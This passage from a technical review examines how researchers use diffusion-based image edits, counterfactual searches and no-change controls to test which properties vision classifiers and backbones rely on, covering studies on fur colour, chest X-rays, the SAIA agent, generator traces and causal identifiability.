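| Dark dogs lightened | 0.0011 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 |

The biased models now stand out. In every row, the model that had trained on the kind of animal in the original photographs scores highest. For example, the model trained on dark dogs had also trained on light cats, so its confidence in "cat" was probably high at first and could drop further as the fur darkened.

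The averages include failed edits. For ten light dogs whose edits Penzel and Denzler had checked by eye, the scores were much higher: 0.0060 for the unbiased model, and 0.0086 and 0.0089 for the biased ones. Prompted edits of the background caused more problems. In one photograph, the editor mainly changed the animal, despite being instructed to keep its fur colour, and in another it replaced the animal entirely. For the larger background test, Penzel and Denzler therefore switched to a formula that darkens or brightens pixels towards the edges of the picture.

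They also tested whether the score could predict whether an edit to a given photograph would change the model's output. For the two biased models, it was right 84% and 82% of the time. The best of six methods that highlight important image areas was right 68% and 67% of the time. This comparison favours the score because the score is calculated from the model's outputs on the edited images, and the task was to predict changes in those outputs. The highlighting methods had to rely on differences between their maps for the original and edited images.

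### What the guidance scale measures

The score's formula treats equal steps along the series as equal steps in the property. But a text scale of 10 does not make fur twice as dark as a scale of 5, and the result also depends on the photograph. Penzel and Denzler show pairs of animals, edited with the same instruction and settings, whose fur starts to change at clearly different text scales. In a further test, changing the image guidance scale also shifted the point at which the classifiers' predictions changed.

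In an invented example of how this can mislead, the same classifier gives its output for "cat" on two edited photographs of dogs. Brightness runs from 0 to 255.

| Text scale | Fur brightness, dog A | Output, dog A | Fur brightness, dog B | Output, dog B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.05 | 195 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.50 | 190 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 60 | 0.80 | 115 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 50 | 0.85 | 60 | 0.80 |

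At a scale of 6, the classifier appears to be far more sensitive to fur colour for dog A than for the other dog. But when its output is plotted against brightness, the curves for the two dogs are nearly the same. Averaging the outputs at each scale would also make a sudden switch look like a gradual rise if the switch happened at a different scale for each photograph.

Uneven steps affect the score less than they affect the curve, because when the output only rises, the score depends on the first and last versions and not on the spacing between them. It still depends on how dark the fur is in the last version. Measuring the fur's brightness in every version would solve most of the problem, but properties such as looking tired have no equally simple measurement.

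### Patches, toy animals and grey hair

In two of their other experiments, Penzel and Denzler varied a quantity they could set exactly. The first tested classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. In the medical images Penzel and Denzler used, coloured patches on the skin often appear next to harmless moles, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign of healthy skin. They blended such patches into melanoma images, raising the patches' opacity from 0 to 1.

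| Network | Trained without patches | Trained with patches on half of the harmless moles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

As the patch became opaque, the ResNet-18 trained with patches changed its prediction, on average, from melanoma to harmless, which is the more dangerous mistake. This is better evidence of reliance than the fur edits provide, because the opacity is known and blending does not change the lesion unless the patch covers it. But a formula can add a patch only because a patch is a separate object, and it could not make the lesion's own border more irregular.

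The second experiment used photographs of a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable to measure how well CLIP matched each picture with the right name. The match was best when the toy stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. These are real photographs, so no image generator can have caused the effect. But turning a toy also changes how much of its outline is visible, and that may affect the match more than the angle does.

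For their experiment on faces, Penzel and Denzler returned to prompted edits. They trained eight kinds of network to classify people as young or old, each once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet. After each of 100 rounds of training, they tested how the network responded as an image editor turned one young person's hair grey. The average score for this response was higher for the pretrained version of all eight, and it fluctuated strongly during training. Two DenseNets classified the original photograph correctly after every round, but the edit changed their answers only after some rounds. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures can therefore stay steady while its reliance on hair colour changes.

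The comparison between pretrained and random weights is less convincing. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a SwinT-S network that started from random weights reached only 50.25% accuracy, no better than guessing. Its weak response to grey hair may simply mean it had learned very little. All of these scores also come from a single face.

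### An agent that looks for shortcuts

Penzel and Denzler have to name a property before they can test it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that searches for properties automatically. SAIA runs the same kinds of experiment as MAIA, but it uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tests a classifier's or detector's score for a target such as "vase". For example, it might change the colour of a suit to see whether a suit detector's score falls.

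When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. All twenty include the target, but only the first ten include the suspected property. If the two groups' average scores aren't far enough apart, SAIA uses the results to form new hypotheses and starts again. It can repeat this up to ten times but usually stops after two to four rounds. In one case, it first hypothesized that a teddy bear detector responded more strongly in educational settings. In the test pictures, a child playing with the bear seemed to matter more.

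Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models, each built to rely on a known property. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the detector's score if the property is missing. The models cover 18 kinds of reliance, such as on the object's colour, its background, or the age or gender of the person using it. Some are deliberately unusual, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties on women.

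SAIA's descriptions predicted these models' scores better than descriptions from agents without the self-check, and they generally improved from round to round. But the margin over the other methods was modest. When the reliance was strong, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than a competitor's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Ten additional models relied on two properties each. For five of them, both properties had to be present for a full score, and SAIA found both in four cases (80%). For the other five, either property was enough, and SAIA found both in only one case (20%). The version without the self-check never found both. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA tends to stop once it has found one property. A bench detector shows another difficulty:

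| Picture | Score if the bench must be wooden and on a beach | Score if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden bench on a beach | High | High |
| Metal bench on a beach | Low | High |
| Wooden bench in a park | Low | High |
| Metal bench in a park | Low | Low |

An agent that chooses high-scoring pictures will probably start with a wooden bench on a beach. If both properties are necessary, changing either one lowers the score. But if either is enough, changing only one has no effect, and the agent could conclude that both are irrelevant. To find them, it has to change both at once, or start from the metal bench in the park and add one property at a time. Testing all four combinations would cover both cases, but the number of combinations doubles with each added property.

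Li and colleagues also used SAIA to examine two widely used networks, CLIP and YOLOv8. They tested YOLOv8, an object detector, for autonomous driving. To check SAIA's conclusions, they selected real photographs with and without each property.

| Network and target | Suspected property | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
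| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but neither comparison uses edit pairs. Pedestrians on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars than other pedestrians, which could explain part of the large gap on real photographs. Erasing the stripes from under the same pedestrian would test the crosswalk's effect directly. A sharp drop in the score would be worrying for a self-driving car. CLIP's result is less troubling, because without a classroom there may be little in a picture to show that someone is a teacher. Li and colleagues leave it to users to decide which kinds of reliance are harmful.

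The image generator can also slow the search. When prompted for a person wearing a tie, it nearly always drew a man, which made it harder to discover that a tie detector relied on the wearer being a man. SAIA still reached the right conclusion but needed more rounds.

### Ranking many properties

Two other methods compare a list of properties across a dataset. DEPICT (Jabbour et al., 2024) adapts a standard test for classifiers of tabular data, in which the researcher shuffles one column and measures how much accuracy falls. Images have no columns, so DEPICT shuffles a concept, such as the background, among the images' captions and uses a diffusion model to generate new images from the changed captions. The concept's importance is the fall in accuracy compared with images generated from the unchanged captions.

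Suppose there are 100 captions of waterbirds, 95 of which mention water, and 100 of landbirds, 95 of which mention land. After shuffling, about half of each group will mention water. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only the scenery would fall from 95% to about 50%, while the accuracy of one that uses only the bird wouldn't change. Both sets of images are generated, so comparing them removes the generator's effect as long as that effect is the same for both. But each image is new, so DEPICT measures a concept's importance across the dataset and can't explain the classifier's answer for a particular photograph. It also can't test a concept that the captions don't mention.

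DiffEx, from Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025), gets its list of properties from a vision-language model, which arranges them in a hierarchy. For a face classifier, "beard" might branch into "goatee" and other styles. A diffusion model edits images to add each property, and DiffEx ranks the properties by how much they change the classifier's score. The ranking can show that an effect attributed to a broad property, such as "beard", comes from a narrower one, such as "goatee". However, like Rombach and colleagues' ranking of concepts for FaceNet, it may partly reflect the size of each edit.

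### Starting from the decision

Counterfactual explanations reverse the order of inquiry. The researcher chooses a different answer, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat, and searches for a small change to the picture that produces it. In general form, the search looks for

*x*′ = argmin [loss(*F*(*x*′), new answer) + *λ* · distance(*x*, *x*′)]

where *x* is the original picture, the loss is low when the classifier gives the new answer, and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours staying close to the original. If the search may adjust pixels freely, it usually finds faint noise that fools the classifier but looks like nothing to a person. DVCE (Augustin and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches with a diffusion model, steering each denoising step towards the new answer and the original picture. It also draws on a second classifier, trained to resist such noise. DiG-IN, a 2024 method from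 the same research group, adjusts the inputs of a diffusion model until its output has the desired effect. It can also search for pictures on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible.

These searches can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two of their weaknesses. First, several properties can change together. If a classifier for blond hair was trained on photographs in which most blond people are women, the most direct way to change its answer may also change make-up and apparent gender along with hair colour. Second, many fast methods find only one way to change each classifier's answer and miss other properties that would also change it.

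Their method, DiDAE, moves one feature at a time. It encodes the picture as a vector *z* with a frozen backbone such as CLIP and takes a list of directions from, for example, a sparse autoencoder. A linear approximation of the classifier, *P*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*, gives the distance along a direction *v* at which the answer should change:

*δ** = −*P*(*z*) / (*w* · *v*)

If *P*(*z*) is 2 and *w* · *v* is −0.5, the features have to move 4 units. DiDAE never moves a feature beyond its range in real images. If that range allows only 3 units, DiDAE skips the direction for this picture when ranking directions. Otherwise a diffusion model decodes the altered vector into an image, and the real classifier classifies it. A direction earns a point if the classification changes and the intended feature, measured again in the decoded image, has moved the right way. This check doesn't rule out that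 other features also moved and caused the change.

Bender and colleagues used DiDAE on a DINOv3 classifier that separates railway freight cars from railway passenger cars. Among the 6,144 directions of an existing autoencoder, one labelled "tracks" changed the classifier's answer in 40 verified cases. The before-and-after pictures showed that this label was too broad, since the direction stood for a central view down a receding track, not for rails in general. The researchers then added altered pictures with their original class labels to the training data. Average accuracy across the combinations of car type and track view rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. This improvement doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the decoded pictures, so it is good evidence that the classifier had relied on the view.

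DiDAE is also much faster than methods that search by gradual adjustment. On a synthetic dataset of squares, it made about 48 counterfactuals per second, while SCE, the strongest of the slower methods, took about 50 seconds to make each one. However, SCE's counterfactuals were more useful for repairing the classifier on this dataset, with a gain of 90.6% compared with 77.0% for DiDAE.

A search for changed answers misses properties that affect the output without changing the answer. In Penzel and Denzler's unbiased classifier, for example, black fur raised the output for "cat" but never changed the answer. Such a search also can't show that a property is irrelevant, because it may have changed the answer through a different property that was easier to alter. A prompted edit can provide evidence of irrelevance if the edit works and the researcher also tests the property in combination with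 others. The two approaches work best in sequence. If a counterfactual search suggests that the view down the track matters, an editor can change that view in new photographs of railway cars, keeping the cars the same, to measure how often the classifier's answer changes.

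## Side effects, generator traces and the limits of causal claims

An image editor prompted to change the view down a railway track may also change the cars, the lighting or the image grain. A network's response to the edited photograph may then be due to one of these unrequested changes. Some of them are visible and others are not, and each kind needs its own control.

### Changes that accompany the requested one

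When two things nearly always appear together in an editor's training images, a prompt to change one may also change the other. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so most X-rays that show a drain also show a pneumothorax. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and found that removing a pneumothorax by prompt alone could also remove the drain. If a classifier's answer then changes, the classifier may have been relying on either the pneumothorax or the drain.

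Their editing method, RadEdit, uses two masks. The edit mask marks where the prompt applies, and the keep mask marks what must stay as it was. The remaining area may adjust to the edit, which avoids visible seams. The method first finds a series of noise values that reproduces the original X-ray. At each denoising step it then predicts the noise with and without the prompt and combines the predictions:

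*ẽ* = *e*(∅) + *M*(edit) · *w* · [*e*(*T*) − *e*(∅)]

Here *M*(edit) is 1 inside the edit mask and 0 outside, *T* is the prompt, and *w* is a guidance scale of 15. The prompt has no direct effect outside the mask, so even this high scale can't exaggerate changes there. After each step, the method restores the original inside the keep mask, as DiffEdit does outside its single mask. This restoration comes last, so the original is kept wherever the two masks overlap. If a drain crosses the collapsed area, signs of disease under the drain's mask would remain after the edit. Pérez-García and colleagues assume that such overlaps are rare.

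In two experiments, RadEdit removed a disease from images to test classifiers that had probably learned a shortcut. All the positive COVID-19 training images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the source, for example from the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. RadEdit removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 images and kept everything else. For pneumothorax, it produced 628 images with a drain but no pneumothorax, while the real test set had only 16 such images.

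The table's "weak" classifiers learned from the biased collections, while the "strong" ones learned from data or labels that made the shortcut less useful.

| Accuracy | Weak, real images | Weak, edited images | Strong, real images | Strong, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 99.1% | 5.5% | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 93.3% | 17.9% | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The strong classifiers are included to rule out faulty edits as the reason the weak classifiers did badly. If the edits had failed, or had left artefacts that look like disease, the strong classifiers should have done badly too. The check works well for COVID-19. For pneumothorax, the strong classifier lost 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this drop to some remaining reliance on the drain, but imperfect edits would have the same effect. The check also can't rule out an artefact that affects only the weak classifier.

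In a third experiment, they added abnormalities to images of healthy lungs and had models trace the lungs' outlines. They scored the tracings with the Dice score, which is 100 when two outlines enclose exactly the same area. Adding a pacemaker lowered the weak model's score from 97.4 to 85.0 and the strong model's from 95.5 to 87.3. Because the strong model's score also fell considerably here, the edits themselves may have caused part of the drop.

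The masks helped. After an edit that added fluid to the lungs, the strong model scored 93.9 with RadEdit and 80.1 with a prompt alone, because the prompt alone shifted the edges of the lungs. Automatic masks from DiffEdit, which compares two noise predictions to find the area to edit, were a poor substitute. They had a Dice score of only 18.4 against hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax and often included the drain.

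A mask can't separate an intended change from a side effect in the same part of the image. If an editor switches on a bedside lamp, a keep mask over the bed would block the light that should fall there. Without that mask, the editor may light the bedding correctly but also smooth out its creases or change its pattern. A mask around a car's rims protects the door but still allows the editor to redraw the spokes while making them red. Pérez-García and colleagues couldn't use an enlarged heart as an edit in their lung test, because a larger heart changes the correct outline of the lungs.

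### Traces of the generator

RadEdit works on latents, as most current editors do, so even the area under the keep mask passes through a compression network, or autoencoder, on its way back to pixels. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain why this leaves a trace. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error produces roughly the average of all the images that fit the latents *z*. The variance of the original pixels *x* splits into two parts:

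Var(*x*) = Var(E[*x*|*z*]) + E[Var(*x*|*z*)]

The reconstruction keeps only what the latents can hold. They have no room for most of the sensor noise and very fine grain, so the reconstructed photograph is slightly too smooth everywhere. Real autoencoders also train on other goals, but Nebioglu and colleagues found the same loss of fine detail in them.

A detector of generated images flagged 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs that had only gone through the autoencoder. It flagged 89% of photographs in which a diffusion model had repainted a small area, and still flagged 88% after the real content was put back into that area. The detector was therefore responding to the unedited background. The autoencoder alone accounted for 97.3% of the change in the background's mix of coarse and fine detail.

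Unlike that detector, general-purpose backbones are not built to find such traces, but their features can still contain them. Whether a probe finds the trace depends on the layer and on the probe's training. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) found that simple classifiers on the final features of recent backbones almost never flagged photographs that had only passed through an autoencoder. Pandey (2026) got a similar result with DINOv3 in *Déjà VAE*, where classifiers trained on fully generated images flagged 15 to 25% of autoencoder copies. But classifiers trained on such copies flagged 50% of them at the final layer and 98% at layers 8 to 18 of 24.

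Pandey also tested whether the trace is just blur. For each photograph, he made a blurred version whose pixel error matched that of the autoencoder copy. DINOv3's middle layers responded very differently to the two, so they respond to something more specific than blur. CLIP's middle layers distinguished them only partly. These results are for the class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image. Vectors for individual patches, especially in early layers, mostly reflected how smooth the picture was.

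This matters for Krey and colleagues' experiments, which measured DINOv3 at the sixth, ninth and last of its 12 blocks. By relative depth, the first two fall within the range where Pandey found the strongest trace. Pandey didn't test any backbone trained with labels, so we don't know how strongly ConvNeXt and SwinV2 respond.

The trace can also lower a probe's accuracy without removing the information it needs. *Where to Generate Touch* (2026) used CLIP features to recognise materials in images from touch sensors. A probe trained on real images was 32.1% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 22.0%, 27.0% or 24.0% on images passed through one of three autoencoders. Training a new probe on the reconstructed images restored accuracy to between 31.1% and 32.1%. The features still held the information, but in a form the first probe could not use. A researcher who applied the first probe to edited images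 could easily mistake the autoencoder's effect for an effect of the edit.

Other networks may hardly react. *PRISM* (2025) reports that reconstructing medical images without editing them changed a classifier's scores by close to zero. Small parts are more at risk than large ones. *TokBench* (2025) found that autoencoders lose the most detail in small text and small faces. Reconstruction might therefore change a car's rims noticeably but leave its doors nearly the same, so the size of the trace has to be measured on the rims themselves.

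### The no-change control

A no-change control splits the displacement into two parts. If *a*, *c* and *b* are the features of the original, the control and the edited image, then

*b* − *a* = (*c* − *a*) + (*b* − *c*)

An edited image differs from the original partly because of what the editor does regardless of the request, and partly because of what the request adds. Suppose the original gives *a* = (10, 0, 0), the control gives *c* = (10, 0, 2) and the edited image gives *b* = (10, 3, 2). Subtracting *a* from *b* gives (0, 3, 2), but the 2 has nothing to do with the request. Subtracting *c* from *b* instead gives (0, 3, 0).

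The idea has a formal counterpart in the composition axiom of causal theory, which requires that setting a property to the value it already has leave everything else unchanged. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) turned this axiom into a test for image models. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) describes running the test by repeating the empty edit several times and measuring how far the image drifts from the original. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) points out that researchers can run this test without knowing how the true image would have changed, because the correct output is the original.

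The control has to use exactly the same editor. Pandey used two nearly identical versions of the image generator SDXL's autoencoder to copy pictures SDXL had made, and scored how closely each copy matched the original. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, he could recognise 100% of the pictures as generated with the matching version, but only 7% to 30.5% with the other, depending on how he matched the real photographs in size. A control made with a slightly different version of the editor could therefore leave much of the generator's trace in place.

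Passing the original through the autoencoder alone isn't enough either. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) put pictures from several generators through one shared autoencoder, then trained a ResNet-50 to identify the source. The classifier identified every source correctly, both with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and with Qwen-Image's, so some of the signature comes from earlier steps. Nebioglu and colleagues found almost no such contribution, but their measurement used frozen background latents. An editor that regenerates the whole picture from an instruction could leave more of its own style in the result.

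A good result on the control can also be misleading. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a useless model that always returns its input would pass this test perfectly. The editing method in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* moves the latents by the difference between predictions for the new and old descriptions, so every step is zero when the descriptions are identical. The control then includes the autoencoder's trace but none of the changes that the denoising steps would make in a real edit.

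Guidance causes a related problem because it amplifies whatever the instruction changes, and an empty instruction gives it little to amplify. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits the composition test because it's unclear which properties guidance should strengthen when nothing changes. A real but unrelated edit of about the same size, like the straw hat in the test for horns, is therefore a useful second control.

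### Images outside the training range

Even a clean edit can produce a picture unlike anything in the network's training data. The network still computes features for it, but we may learn little from them about how the network handles ordinary photographs.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *ImageNet-E* that when accuracy falls on a new set of pictures, it can be hard to tell whether the changed property or the unfamiliar kind of picture is responsible. They therefore changed the background, size, position or direction of animals in 4,352 ImageNet photographs and used a diffusion model to blend each animal into its surroundings. They compared the edited images with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the feature statistics of two collections of images and is lower when they are more alike. For changes of size, pasting the animal in without blending gave a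 distance of 50.64, and blending reduced this to 32.59.

Blending helped, but 32.59 is hard to interpret without the distance between two sets of real photographs of the same size. Making the backgrounds more complex lowered the tested networks' accuracy by 9.23% on average. However, the method added complexity by strengthening the patterns that make up the image at every scale, which could itself produce unusual textures. Busy scenery therefore may not have caused the drop.

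A picture can also be unusual because of what it shows, which better image quality wouldn't change. Krey and colleagues asked for birds with bright blue plumage and an unchanged species, which for most species means a bird that doesn't exist. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. An X-ray with a drain and no pneumothorax was rare in the training data, but hospitals do see such patients, so a doctor would want to know that the classifier fails on it. A network's response to a blue sparrow is better evidence about its limits than about how it recognises sparrows.

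Researchers can measure how unusual an edited image is for a given network by using distances in its feature space. They find the distance from each of many held-out photographs to its nearest neighbour among other real photographs. If 95% of these distances are below 18, say, and an edited car with red rims is 30 from the nearest real photograph, its features deserve little weight. The measure fails when the network ignores the unusual part, because the network will then place the image among ordinary ones. Photographs of real cars with red rims are a better check where they exist.

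### Blind spots that the models share

Checking edits with a second model catches only the mistakes that model can recognise. Suppose a judge model misses a certain editing mistake 10% of the time. Two such judges would both miss it 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but nearly 10% of the time if they were trained on similar images and shared the same weakness.

Several of the studies have overlaps of this kind. Krey and colleagues used an editor and a judge from the Qwen family. RadEdit interprets prompts with the text encoder of BioViL-T, a model for X-rays and radiology reports, and also uses BioViL-T to score the finished edits. Pérez-García and colleagues discarded images with a score below 0.2, but warn that the score may be biased and is unsuited to detecting artefacts. Penzel and Denzler sorted their cat and dog images by fur colour using LLaVA, which their editor also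 used to interpret instructions. If LLaVA tends to mistake a shadow for dark fur, the same error could enter both the training groups and the edits. Penzel and Denzler reduced this risk by checking the sorting by hand.

The tested network can share the blind spot too. In many photographs, police lights appear on cars with police markings. An editor asked to add the lights might also add a faint stripe along the door. If the judge accepted the stripe as natural and the network responded to it, the test would seem to show that the network represents police lights. A judge from another developer helps less if it learned from the same web pictures. A pixel comparison outside the roof would reveal the stripe because it doesn't rely on learned associations. Ideally, people who check a sample should list every difference they see without knowing the edit instruction.

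### Two causal models behind the same photographs

Better editors and judges would leave a more basic problem unsolved. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) ask when data can determine what a given photograph would have looked like if one property had been different.

Their framework is the structural causal model, which has hidden variables with given probabilities and functions that compute each visible property from the hidden variables and other properties. To find out what would have happened if a property had been different, one keeps the hidden variables as they were, sets that property to its new value and recomputes everything that depends on it. Likewise, an editor that makes the person in a photograph older should turn the hair grey if age would have that effect, and leave the rest unchanged.

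Pan and Bareinboim prove that ordinary images and their labels almost never determine the answer. In one of their examples, both of the models below use a hidden coin toss to help decide whether a person smiles. Age has no influence in model A, while getting older reverses the result in model B.

| Hidden coin | Model A, young | Model A, old | Model B, young | Model B, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
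| Heads | Smiling | Smiling | Smiling | Not smiling |
| Tails | Not smiling | Not smiling | Not smiling | Smiling |

Under either model, half of the young people and half of the old people smile, so both produce the same collection of photographs. But the models predict different results for every edit. If a smiling young man had been older, he would still be smiling under model A but not under model B. More photographs could not show which model is right, because each photograph shows a person at only one age.

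Common sense favours model A, but it relies on knowledge that isn't in the photographs. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) lists three usual tests of soundness for cases without a known answer: an empty edit should change nothing, an edit should achieve its purpose, and reversing it should restore the original. These tests don't rule out model B, which passes all three. It even passes the reversal test, because making the person young again brings the smile back.

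One way to add outside knowledge is a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show which properties can affect which others. Pan and Bareinboim prove that even a correct diagram doesn't determine the edited image, but their example of grey hair shows that it can rule out some possibilities. Suppose that 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Without a diagram, the difference could be due entirely to a hidden factor that influences both age and hair colour in the data, with ageing itself having no effect. Making a young person older would then never turn their hair grey. A diagram in which age affects hair colour, with no hidden common cause, excludes this explanation.

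It still leaves a range of answers. For example, suppose 20 of 100 young people have grey hair, and 40 would have it if all 100 were old. At most 20 of those 40 already have grey hair, so the other 20 to 40 must come from the 80 who don't. The chance that a young person without grey hair would have it when old is therefore between 25% and 50%. Pan and Bareinboim give two models that fit the same data and the same diagram, one with a chance of 25% and the other with 40%.

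Their partial remedy is to constrain only a "care set" of labelled properties that the user considers important, such as age and gender. A suitable generator must reproduce the observed data, and its probabilities for how an edit affects these properties must fall within the range that the data and the diagram allow. For gender, that range is a single value: making a man older leaves him a man with probability 1. For hair colour, it would be 25% to 50%. Properties outside the care set, such as the smile or the background, may change in any way.

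This guarantee is real, but it's poorly suited to testing a vision network, because the network receives the whole picture and can respond to properties the user didn't list. The method also needs a correct diagram and labels for every property in the care set, and photographs of parked cars don't come with these.

### Whether local edits avoid the theorem

Penzel and Denzler, who edited the fur of individual cats and dogs, acknowledge that the theorem applies to editing models. In a supplement to their paper, they write that they focus on local inputs and interventions to avoid violating it. They also point out that people can check whether the right property changed in each edited image, which they compare to a care set. They add that their editor learned from synthetic examples of edits rather than from ordinary photographs alone.

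The appeal to local edits is unconvincing as it stands. Pan and Bareinboim's result is about how one given photograph would have looked, and the smiling man is such a case, so working with one photograph at a time removes none of the ambiguity. The synthetic examples don't remove it either. They were made with Prompt-to-Prompt and an image generator trained on ordinary pictures, so they reflect which features that generator tends to change together.

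Penzel and Denzler's experiments partly support a better defence. Studying a network doesn't require knowing how the dog would really have looked with black fur. The network stays fixed, so a change in its answer must come from a difference between the two images, and the theorem doesn't affect that conclusion.

A claim that names the cause, such as "the fur colour changed the answer", is true only if no other difference between the two images could have changed the answer. Looking at the images can rule out a changed ear or a missing collar, but not an autoencoder's trace. Such side effects limit claims about what the network responded to, which is a separate problem from the theorem's limit on claims about what would have happened in the world. The controls in the previous sections address side effects, the only problem of the two that matters for many questions about a network.

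### A protocol for rim colour

Suppose we want to test whether a layer encodes the colour of a car's rims, in the sense used so far: the layer responds to a change of colour, and its features carry information about the colour. A careful test could start with 200 photographs of cars with silver rims and compare several versions of each.

1. Make a no-change control with the same editor, settings and seeds as the real edit.
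2. Turn the rims red.
3. As an unrelated edit, give the rims a different spoke pattern but keep them silver. Choose a pattern that changes about as many pixels by about as much as the red paint does.
4. Repeat each version with five seeds. The random part of the average displacement then shrinks to about 45% of its size for a single seed (1/√5).
5. Repeat everything with a second editor from another developer that uses a different autoencoder.
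6. Outline the rims by hand. Compare features inside the outline, and use the area outside it to look for side effects.
7. Photograph ten real cars from a tripod, first with silver wheels and then with red ones, in the same light.

The edits alone come to 200 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 6,000 images, which would take about 50 hours at the 30 seconds per edit that Krey and colleagues needed.

The table gives invented results for two layers. Each number is 1 minus the median cosine similarity on the rims, so larger numbers mean a larger difference.

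| Comparison | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| No-change control and original | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| New spokes and control | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Red rims and control, first editor | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Two red versions with different seeds | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Red rims and control, second editor | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Red and silver rims, real photographs | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The two layers would look much alike if we had only the third row. Layer A responds far more to red paint than to new spokes, gives nearly the same result with both editors, and responds about as strongly to real red wheels as to edited ones. Layer B responds to almost anything the first editor does, and its responses to two red versions of the same car differ nearly as much as its responses to a red version and the control. It responds only weakly to real paint.

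To test whether layer A carries information about the colour, one can train a linear probe to tell the first editor's red versions from its no-change controls. Both kinds of image have been through the editor, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting the editor's traces. The next step is to test the probe on cars it hasn't seen, first with the second editor's images and then with the real photographs. A probe that had learned some peculiarity of how the first editor paints red would probably fail there. A probe could still pass by detecting red anywhere in the image, so the test should include silver-rimmed cars with red bodies or red objects nearby.

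Each study used only part of such a protocol. Krey and colleagues measured features inside masks and compared their learned shifts with random ones of equal length, but they used one editor and one seed, and their list of edits includes neither a no-change control nor real before-and-after photographs. Pérez-García and colleagues used hand-drawn masks and a second, stronger predictor, but they compared RadEdit with other editing methods only to see which preserved the anatomy better. Penzel and Denzler compared a background edit with the fur edit but did not match their sizes, and their real photographs showed rotating toys instead of animals with different fur. Pandey used a no-change copy, a blur of matching strength and eight autoencoders, but he was studying the generator traces themselves and made no prompted edits.
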